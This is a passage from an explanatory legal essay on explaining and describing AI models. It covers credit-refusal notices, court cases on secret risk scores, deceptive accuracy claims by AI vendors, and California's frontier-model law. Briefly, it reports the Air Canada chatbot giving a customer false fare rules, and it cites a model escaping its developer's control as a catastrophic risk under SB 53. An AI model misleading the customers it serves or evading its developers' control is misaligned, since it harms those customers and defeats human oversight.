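| ECOA | Lenders must give specific reasons for adverse action | In force |
| Regulation B and its interpretations, on notices | Reasons must be the principal ones and describe factors actually used; the closest reason on a form is not enough | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 | Opacity is no defence; lenders must be able to validate approximations | Withdrawn 12 May 2025 |
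| Circular 2023-03 | How the rules on sample forms apply to complex models and unusual data | Withdrawn 12 May 2025 |
| Regulation B, on discriminatory effects | A neutral practice may be unlawful because of its effects | Removed from 21 July 2026 |

The main loss is the circular's endnote on validation. The remaining rules require accurate reasons but do not expressly require a lender to test its explanation software. A lender that never tests it has probably complied if the reasons happen to be right. Wrong reasons can violate the Act even without the circular, because the Act makes no exception for complicated models. But applicants can seldom spot such errors, so detecting them depends largely on whether an enforcement agency asks for proof.

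### The Earnest settlement

The CFPB, state attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can all enforce federal consumer financial laws, and some of those laws allow private lawsuits. On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

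The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes the alleged faults in Earnest's refusal notices. Employees who declined applications chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational factors in Earnest's models, such as school rank, degree type and the Cohort Default Rate, which is the average loan default rate associated with a college. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into that model.

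A more accurate explanation method would not have helped an employee whose menu lacked the right reason. Regulation B already prohibited the alleged practice of choosing the nearest available reason. The Attorney General alleged that the notices violated ECOA and Regulation B, and therefore the state's consumer protection law. That argument does not depend on the CFPB's circulars.

Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, a term the settlement does not define. It must also be able to validate every reason on every notice. This validation requirement is more demanding than the CFPB's endnote, which a lender might have tried to satisfy by testing its software on a sample. The settlement binds only Earnest, but it gives other lenders in Massachusetts some idea of what the state might ask them to prove.

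### Less reason to look for unequal effects

The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups, and that its use of the Cohort Default Rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. As in the European case, accurate refusal letters would not have revealed this.

Until July 2026, Regulation B gave lenders a reason to investigate such disparities. Under its "effects test", a neutral practice could violate ECOA even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A claimant had to show that the practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could answer that the practice served a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The claimant could still win by showing that a less harmful practice would reasonably meet the same need.

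That last stage made the vendor's other candidate networks relevant, as under the EU's Race Equality Directive, so a careful lender had good reason to look for less harmful alternatives before a claimant did. Blattner and Spiess found that dropping the few inputs that contributed most to a disparity did little to improve fairness and made predictions significantly worse. They also found that automated methods that accounted for fairness and accuracy together produced a range of more useful alternatives.

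The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. Under the amended interpretations, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis.

This probably weakens the incentive to find hidden behaviour more than the loss of the circulars did. Under the CFPB's reading, an unintended disparity is not unlawful, though an inaccurate letter still is. Testing may even seem risky, because a lender that finds a disparity and keeps the model anyway has created a document that a claimant could cite as evidence of intent. The compliance staff who relied on the vendor's probe report would now find it easier to justify not testing further.

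The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down. NCLC, a consumer advocacy organisation, argues that the CFPB has overturned fifty years of consistent interpretation by regulators and courts. The CFPB says it is bringing Regulation B into line with the wording of the Act.

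The federal Fair Housing Act still covers unintended discrimination in mortgage lending, and some states' laws cover it for other loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with unequal effects may violate state law. Massachusetts based its claim about the Cohort Default Rate partly on ECOA, so a similar claim would now be safer under state law. A national lender still has good reason to compare refusal rates between groups, but a lender that makes only car loans in states that require proof of intent has much less reason to do so.

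## What must public authorities disclose about the models they rely on?

Whether a public authority's decision is lawful often depends partly on the reasons it gives. By contrast, a lender that sends an inaccurate refusal letter may face a penalty, but the refusal usually stands. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a judge who passes sentence without explaining the reasoning has misused the court's discretion. The US Constitution also forbids public bodies from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process, which normally means telling them the case against them and letting them answer it.

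People dealing with the state also usually cannot switch to another provider. Suppose the US Department of Agriculture licensed the vendor's credit model for its direct loans to farmers. Applicants for these loans generally have to show that they cannot get enough credit elsewhere, so a farmer whom the model wrongly rejects has no other lender to try.

### Four cases

*Loomis* concerned risk scores used in sentencing. A federal court in Texas considered secret scores for teachers in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), and the Supreme Court of Canada considered psychological tests for prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The English litigation over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, involved no machine learning.

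| Case | What the public body disclosed | What the person could check | What the court required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing scores, Wisconsin | The scores and 21 questions with the defendant's answers, but not the weights | Whether the answers were right | Written warnings, limits on use, and other reasons that support the sentence |
| Teacher scores, Houston | The scores and a general account of the method | Not the calculation | A trial of the due process claim, which the district avoided by settling |
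| Prisoner tests, Canada | The tests and their results | Research on the tests, little of it on Indigenous prisoners | Reasonable steps to find out whether the tests are accurate for Indigenous prisoners |
| Horizon, England | Branch accounts, but not the full record of known faults | Very little | Proper investigation and disclosure, though only after hundreds of convictions |

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with data on similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings when ruling out probation, although the report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison.

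The tool's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin answered that he could check the information behind them, such as his number of arrests, and could point to other evidence that contradicted them. It let judges keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give reasons that supported the sentence independently of the scores. It also required every report with COMPAS scores to carry a warning that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

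Checking the inputs did little to help Loomis. He argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it merely compared each offender with others of the same sex. The two sides could not settle this because the method was secret. The court approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. As with the two credit models that had the same SHAP explanation, the documents fitted two different tools, and Loomis could not find out which one had scored him.

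The warnings do not help a judge much either. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk for minority offenders still does not know whether it has done so for this defendant, or by how much.

In Houston, the school district could dismiss teachers over low scores that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. SAS kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district conceded that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them from the available information. It was also reluctant to correct mistakes, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could alter other teachers' scores.

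The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. Checking the inputs was not enough, because an error in the calculation could get a teacher dismissed and nobody outside SAS could find it. But the judge did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, since a public body can stop using a secret method for dismissals if the method is incompatible with due process. The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The due process claim did not require the teachers to prove the scores wrong, and they lost a separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions.

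It seems odd that the Houston court gave teachers' jobs more protection than the Wisconsin court gave a defendant's liberty. This is partly because the Wisconsin court treated the COMPAS score as one factor among several, whereas a Houston teacher could lose a job mainly because of a model's score. Neither decision binds courts in other states, and the Houston ruling came from a trial court before any trial.

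Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, challenged the prison service's use of five tests to assess him for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The service had known of concerns about the tests since 2000 but had not done the research needed to resolve them.

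The Supreme Court of Canada held that this broke the law, without requiring Ewert to prove that his scores were wrong. It rejected his constitutional claims. The court expected the service to find out whether the tests worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and to change or drop them if necessary, but it did not ban them. In Wisconsin, by contrast, a missing validation study led only to a warning.

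The Canadian approach seems better, because a public body can commission such a study and a defendant cannot. No explanation of Ewert's scores could have replaced the study, since even an exact SHAP calculation describes how a test arrives at a score, not whether people with that score reoffend. However, the ruling rests on a statute about prisons, so it does not give the same right to everyone whom a Canadian agency scores.

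### What carries over from Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches when its Horizon software showed money missing from their accounts. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed convictions en masse.

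English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. Subpostmasters who were prosecuted therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the records of faults belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. The presumption may have mattered less in court than this suggests. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Lawyers may have taken the computer's reliability for granted.

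Horizon was ordinary software. People wrote its rules, and an engineer with enough access could find a bug and show which accounts it had affected. The same imbalance of access exists with AI and is probably worse. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, argued in its evidence to the Ministry that black-box systems make the presumption harder to rebut.

The idea of "working correctly" applies less well to a risk model than to Horizon, which either shows the right balance for a branch account or does not. A risk model can run exactly as its developer intended, with no bug for an engineer to find, and still predict poorly for the person in court.

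### Reform of the English presumption

Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on whoever relied on computer evidence. As Baroness Chakrabarti explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), they had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been operating properly and that any faults had not affected the output. The Law Commission recommended the repeal. The Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service also wanted it, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*.

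The Ministry asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 in February 2026. In March she offered a milder alternative, under which a court would have to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable if someone could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew both amendments. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he had left a meeting with the minister believing she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He added that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

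The government's main objection is that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so requiring proof for every text message and phone record could cause long delays. Parallel Parliament's record shows Baroness Kidron quoting this objection from an earlier debate. Arbuthnot replied that other countries manage. According to a letter the minister had sent him, France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. In the same debate, Kidron asked how a person could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it, which is perhaps the harder question for AI.

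Little had changed by the autumn. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, but it concerned rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay evidence, where those rules would have gone. At its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, the committee agreed that procedure rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so the committee probably could not abolish it, though it might be able to make prosecutors disclose more about their systems.

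Reinstating section 69 would help a future defendant in the subpostmasters' position more than one in Loomis's, because a prosecutor could truthfully show that COMPAS had been "operating properly" without any evidence that its scores predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. Chakrabarti's March amendment referred to reliability, which would at least let a court ask whether they did.

American federal courts are considering a rule aimed more directly at AI, proposed Rule 707, which would apply roughly the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now and planned further study of a revised version.

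### What legal reasons are for

Disclosure helps people challenge a decision, but the law also expects other things from reasons. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four functions:

- Better decisions: officials who know they will have to justify a decision take more care over it.
- Due process: the person affected can prepare a challenge, and a court can review the decision.
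- Human agency: giving reasons treats people as autonomous adults who deserve an answer, and lets officials act as responsible agents themselves.
- Authority: people accept decisions more readily and can use the reasons as guidance, while the institution becomes more accountable.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI outputs serve only the last of these. Having software explain a model's output afterwards does not make the decision more careful. They doubt that such an explanation can acknowledge anyone's agency. For due process, they think methods such as SHAP give experts a clue to investigate, but most people could not use it without help.

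They find the fourth function worrying because an explanation can make people trust a system that does not deserve it. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A public body could therefore use explanations to make its decisions more acceptable without making them better or easier to challenge. They conclude that regulators should reconsider the right to an explanation. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a longer version of the argument, traces the problem to the law's assumption that the decision-maker is human.

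The argument about better decisions seems too quick. Officials still choose the model, set its threshold and decide whether to keep it, and they may do so more carefully if they expect to defend their choices in public. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that the people around a model may change their behavior somewhat, but expect the effect to be small. The Houston district stopped dismissing teachers over scores that nobody could verify, which suggests that a duty to justify can have a large effect when a court enforces it.

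The due process argument applies better to a SHAP ranking than to a statement that a lower debt figure would have changed the result, because a rejected farmer could check that figure and appeal if it was wrong. Under the GDPR, European applicants can already ask public bodies to explain automated decisions, and taking that right away because most explanations are poor would leave them worse off.

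### Human reasons can be inaccurate too

Supporters of models can reply that officials also give inaccurate reasons, and *Loomis* may be an example. At sentencing, the judge said that the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment had ruled out probation. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That may be right, but it can't be tested, because nobody can repeat the sentencing with a judge who has never seen the score. The court also noted that many decisions in criminal justice had rested on intuition or standard practice, so a flawed score may still be an improvement.

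This is a good answer to anyone who wants a model's explanation to be perfect before the state may use it, but a much weaker defence of a model that nobody can check. Officials make different mistakes from one another, while a single model can repeat the same mistake in every case across a state. An appeal court can also hold officials to the reasons they gave. The reply also overlooks an advantage of models: anyone with access can rerun them. With Northpointe's cooperation, an expert could have changed Loomis's recorded sex and seen what happened to the score. The court would have learned much more about the tool from that test than it learned about the sentence from the judge's recollection.

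### Rules for US federal agencies

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. If the Department of Agriculture refused loans mainly because of the vendor's model, it would probably qualify as high-impact.

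Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its real use. If the agency has no access to the code or the model's internals, it can run test cases through the system and study the outputs. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk.

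After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for worsening performance and harmful effects, train the staff who use it and keep suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

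These rules are closer to *Ewert* than to *Loomis* because they require the agency to investigate the tool instead of just warning people about it. They would have exposed the Houston district's failure to audit its scores if they had applied to school districts. They do not bind states, cities or courts.

The US federal rules are weaker on disclosure to individuals. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but the 2025 memorandum dropped that requirement. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses but need not publish the impact assessments. A farmer refused a government loan would still get reasons, because credit law applies to government lenders too. But if an agency used a model in cutting someone's disability benefits, that person might have a right to appeal and still never learn that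 a model was involved.

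## When is an inaccurate description of a model itself unlawful?

A false statement about a model can break the law even if the model never harms anyone. American regulators usually rely on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce, or on similar state laws. Someone who lost money by relying on the statement may also be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation under common law.

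### What each claim requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives customers if it says, does or leaves out something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it, because customers assume that a seller has one. A vendor that advertises 98% accuracy without adequate tests can therefore break the law even if the figure later turns out to be right.

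Negligent misrepresentation requires more. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, lists what a claimant must prove in Canada:

- The speaker owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The speaker made it negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
- That reliance caused a loss.

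Most American courts apply a similar test, but they generally limit the duty to people the speaker intended to guide in a business matter and those the speaker knew someone else would guide with the same information.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Must someone have relied on the statement and lost money? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under the FTC Act | Only the FTC | No |
| Deception under state consumer law | The state's attorney general and, in most states, some buyers | Usually only if a buyer sues |
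| Negligent misrepresentation | The person who relied on the statement | Yes |

The FTC has no authority over banks, so it could act against the lender in the running example only if the lender is not a bank. It could act against the vendor either way.

### A true figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, charging $49 a month for unlimited use. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, students in Norway, not Workado, had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it on Hugging Face. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

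The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text, and Workado ran no tests of its own. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written text.

The FTC itself mistakenly gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% in its April 2025 announcement of the case. That figure is the share of AI-written text that the tool caught. A detector that caught 53.2% of AI-written texts and cleared 95.8% of human-written ones would be right 74.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two. A student afraid of being falsely accused of cheating would care much more about the rate for human-written texts than the rate for AI-written ones.

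The students seem to have documented their work properly. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, a project description that accompanies a sister model, names the training data and labels the main results "in-domain", meaning that the test text was of the same kind as the training text. It also reports that one detector, trained on both Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts, scored 99.7% on the introductions and 82.9% on the abstracts, using a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. A careful buyer would have seen that performance depended heavily on the type of text.

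The lender could easily make Workado's mistake. If it relies on the vendor's card to tell investors that its credit model is 90% accurate, it is making its own claim about its applicants. Everything on the card is true, but the card does not support that claim because the vendor tested the model on past borrowers.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires no payment, but for twenty years Workado must have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim about how well its detectors work. It must keep that evidence, including its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses, along with any tests or complaints that contradict the claim. It also had to email its customers about the settlement.

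The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a further duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The proposed order contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on public statements. The FTC did not list the duty among the final terms either. Customers therefore depend on the FTC to inspect the evidence. This is a pity, because a public summary would have let a buyer spot the original problem in a few minutes.

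### An error rate without a definition

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General's office said the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. The office did not publish a measured error rate for comparison.

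Such a low rate is hard to establish. If severe errors occur independently at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in $n$ outputs is $(1 - 0.00001)^n$, which falls to 5% only when $n$ reaches about 300,000. To make the claim with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed clinicians, or some very reliable substitute, to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

The severe error rate also means little until someone defines which errors are severe and whether the rate is per statement or per summary. If the rate is one in 100,000 statements and a typical summary contains 40 statements, the hospital should expect a severe error in roughly one summary in 2,500. If the rate is per summary, it should expect a severe error in one summary in 100,000.

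The settlement addressed this ambiguity. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used for training, what the product is for, and which limitations it knows about or reasonably could know about. Texas therefore used consumer law to require much of what belongs on a model card.

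Pieces paid no penalty. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* quotes the company's response, in which Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its hallucination rate and pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair defence against the charge that the number was false. But without a common system, a hospital cannot interpret the number unless Pieces defines it.

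The hospitals were also sophisticated buyers, and Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* highlights the use of a consumer statute on behalf of businesses. A business with assets of $25 million or more cannot sue under the Texas statute, so a large private hospital would probably have needed a claim in contract or tort. The lender might be in the same position if its vendor's card were wrong.

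### Answering for what a system tells customers

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The airline did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating this rule. Moffatt flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused the reduced fare.

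Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay interest, fees and C$650.88 in damages, which was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights should have cost.

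The case concerned a model's output rather than a description of a model, since the chatbot's mistake was about fares. It would apply more directly if a lender's chatbot told applicants that the credit model ignores where they live. It is also weak authority, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Still, the five elements are well established, and the vendor's report that its model "does not encode ethnicity" fits them fairly well.

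The vendor wrote the report for buyers, so it probably owed the lender a duty of care. The statement goes beyond what a failed probe can establish, and a competent vendor would have known that. Reliance is harder to prove. The compliance staff did skip further tests because of the report, but the vendor could argue that a lender with its own compliance department should have compared refusal rates between groups itself. To prove a loss, the lender would have to show that testing would have revealed the problem in time to avoid at least part of the cost of the discrimination claim. In some American states the lender would face another obstacle, because courts there often let the contract alone decide who bears purely financial losses between the parties.

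### Statements by frontier developers

California has a more specific rule for the most powerful models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The credit model is far too small to be covered.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains this information.

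SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. But a good-faith statement is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This makes the rule closer to negligence than to the FTC Act, under which an honest mistake can still be deceptive.

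Catastrophic risk here covers only specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The misconfigured health tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card would therefore almost certainly fall outside the ban. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no fine for them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators amended the bill to add the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

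A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing can't say anything false. This is more of a concern for interviews and blog posts than for system cards, because large developers have to publish their assessments anyway, and the exemption protects companies that make mistakes despite being careful. A bigger weakness is probably that outsiders can seldom check what a company says about its internal tests. SB 53 deals with this partly by protecting employees in risk-related roles who report violations. California has since adopted standards for independent AI audits, which the governor's office describes as the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

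AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed comparable laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that the state's attorney general could sue large developers for false statements or missing reports. Penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

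Federal law could still override all three. SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, described California in November as still implementing SB 53 while the federal government considered similar questions.

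### When every sentence is true

Workado's claim was false for the text its customers submitted, but a SHAP summary or model card may mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

The law usually lets a seller keep quiet unless a statute, a contract or a special relationship requires disclosure. But a seller who does speak must not leave out facts that make the statement misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, the US Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth. The FTC similarly judges a claim by the overall impression it makes on reasonable members of its intended audience. If they could understand the claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, though not for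 far-fetched misunderstandings.

The refusal letter fits both of the two-factor credit models. An applicant could reasonably conclude from it that paying down the cards would be enough to get the loan, but this is true of only one of them. So the lender cannot tell whether its letter misleads anyone until it reruns the model with lower balances.

Even so, a court probably would not call the letter deceptive. Credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but not instructions for getting approved, and it would be strange to punish a lender for omitting what the law does not require. A court could decide differently if the lender added "Addressing these items will get you approved", because that would be a claim about how the model would respond, and the lender would need evidence for it.

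A model card is more likely to contain a half-truth. Suppose the vendor's card gives refusal rates for women and for Black applicants, and describes the model as "tested for fairness across groups". If the vendor also found that the model refused Black women twice as often as any other group and left that out, the card is misleading because of the omission. If the vendor never tested the combination, it has not hidden anything, but it may still lack a reasonable basis for its broad claim about fairness. A card that only listed the two tests would carry much less legal risk.

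The probe report is harder to judge if the vendor words it accurately. An interpretability researcher would infer very little from the true statement "A linear probe at this layer did no better than guessing." But the vendor sent it to compliance staff who were deciding whether to test for discrimination, and the only plausible reason seems to be to reassure them. Since the intended audience matters, the vendor should probably answer for what those staff would infer.

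Under this reasoning, an omission makes a summary unlawful only if it leads the reader to a false inference that is both reasonable and important to their decision. The reasoning therefore doesn't make every summary unlawful, as vendors could object, even though every summary leaves things out. Many models can fit the same SHAP summary, but that alone deceives nobody, since no applicant reads a refusal letter as a claim that only one model could have produced it.

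### What disclaimers can fix

Disclaimers are most effective in private claims between businesses. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a careless statement could create liability, but the bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The vendor's licence might similarly state that the lender has not relied on the card or the probe report. American courts often enforce such clauses between experienced businesses, though less readily when the seller lied. Air Canada might have had a similar defence, but it never gave the tribunal the contract terms it was relying on.

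A clause in the licence does not bind a regulator, which is not a party to the licence. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not cure a misleading claim. Texas, however, let Pieces keep advertising its metrics as long as it explained them in the same marketing. A disclaimer is more likely to work if it appears beside the claim and corrects the specific mistake readers would otherwise make.

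| True statement | Likely mistake | Wording that would do little | Wording that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card balances were a reason for refusal | Paying them down would be enough | "Reasons are indicative only" | "Lower balances alone would not have changed this decision" |
| The model was 90% accurate in tests | It is 90% accurate for this lender's applicants | "Performance may vary" | "We tested only people who had received loans" |
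| A probe for ethnicity did no better than guessing | The model treats ethnic groups alike | "For information only" | "We did not compare refusal rates between groups" |

The vendor could write the last two corrections from its own records at almost no cost, but it may not want to, because a buyer who read them would probably ask for the missing tests. The lender would have to write the first correction itself, after rerunning the model for each applicant it refused.

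## Who pays when undocumented behaviour causes harm?

A model card can omit the behaviour that injures someone without containing any false or misleading statement. The injured person then has to sue over the harm itself, usually by proving that someone was careless or that a product was defective. Both claims work better for physical injuries than for refused loans, so the first example is a hospital.

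### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose a hospital licenses software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor built the software around a model bought from a separate developer. According to the vendor's card, the tool catches 80% of sepsis cases. The card also gives results by age, sex and ethnicity. Next to each score, the screen lists the inputs with the largest SHAP values.

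A fast heartbeat is a common sign of sepsis. Beta blockers, which many people take for heart disease or high blood pressure, slow the heart, but the model has no input for medication. A patient on beta blockers develops sepsis, and the tool shows a low score with "normal heart rate" as the main reason. The staff wait, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage.

The explanation was accurate, because the heart rate was normal and did lower the score. The card's 80% figure was accurate too. If the hospital sees 300 sepsis cases a year, 60 of them in people on beta blockers, the tool might catch only 36 of those 60 (60%) but 204 of the other 240 (85%). That makes 240 out of 300, or 80%.

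### Was the hospital careless?

To win a negligence claim against the hospital, the patient must prove that it owed a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful hospital would do, and that this caused the injury. The hospital clearly owed a duty of care, but the other two points are in doubt.

The hospital will say it relied on the vendor's card. This is some evidence of care, but the patient can reply that a careful hospital would have checked. Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, following a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. On this test, skipping a precaution is careless if

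$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose the hospital could have run the tool on last year's records and compared the results by medication for $50,000. If the tool had worked as well for patients on beta blockers as for everyone else, it would have caught 15 more cases a year. Suppose that one of those 15 patients suffers harm worth $500,000, and that before testing there seemed to be a one-in-five chance of a gap this large. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the hospital should have paid for the test.

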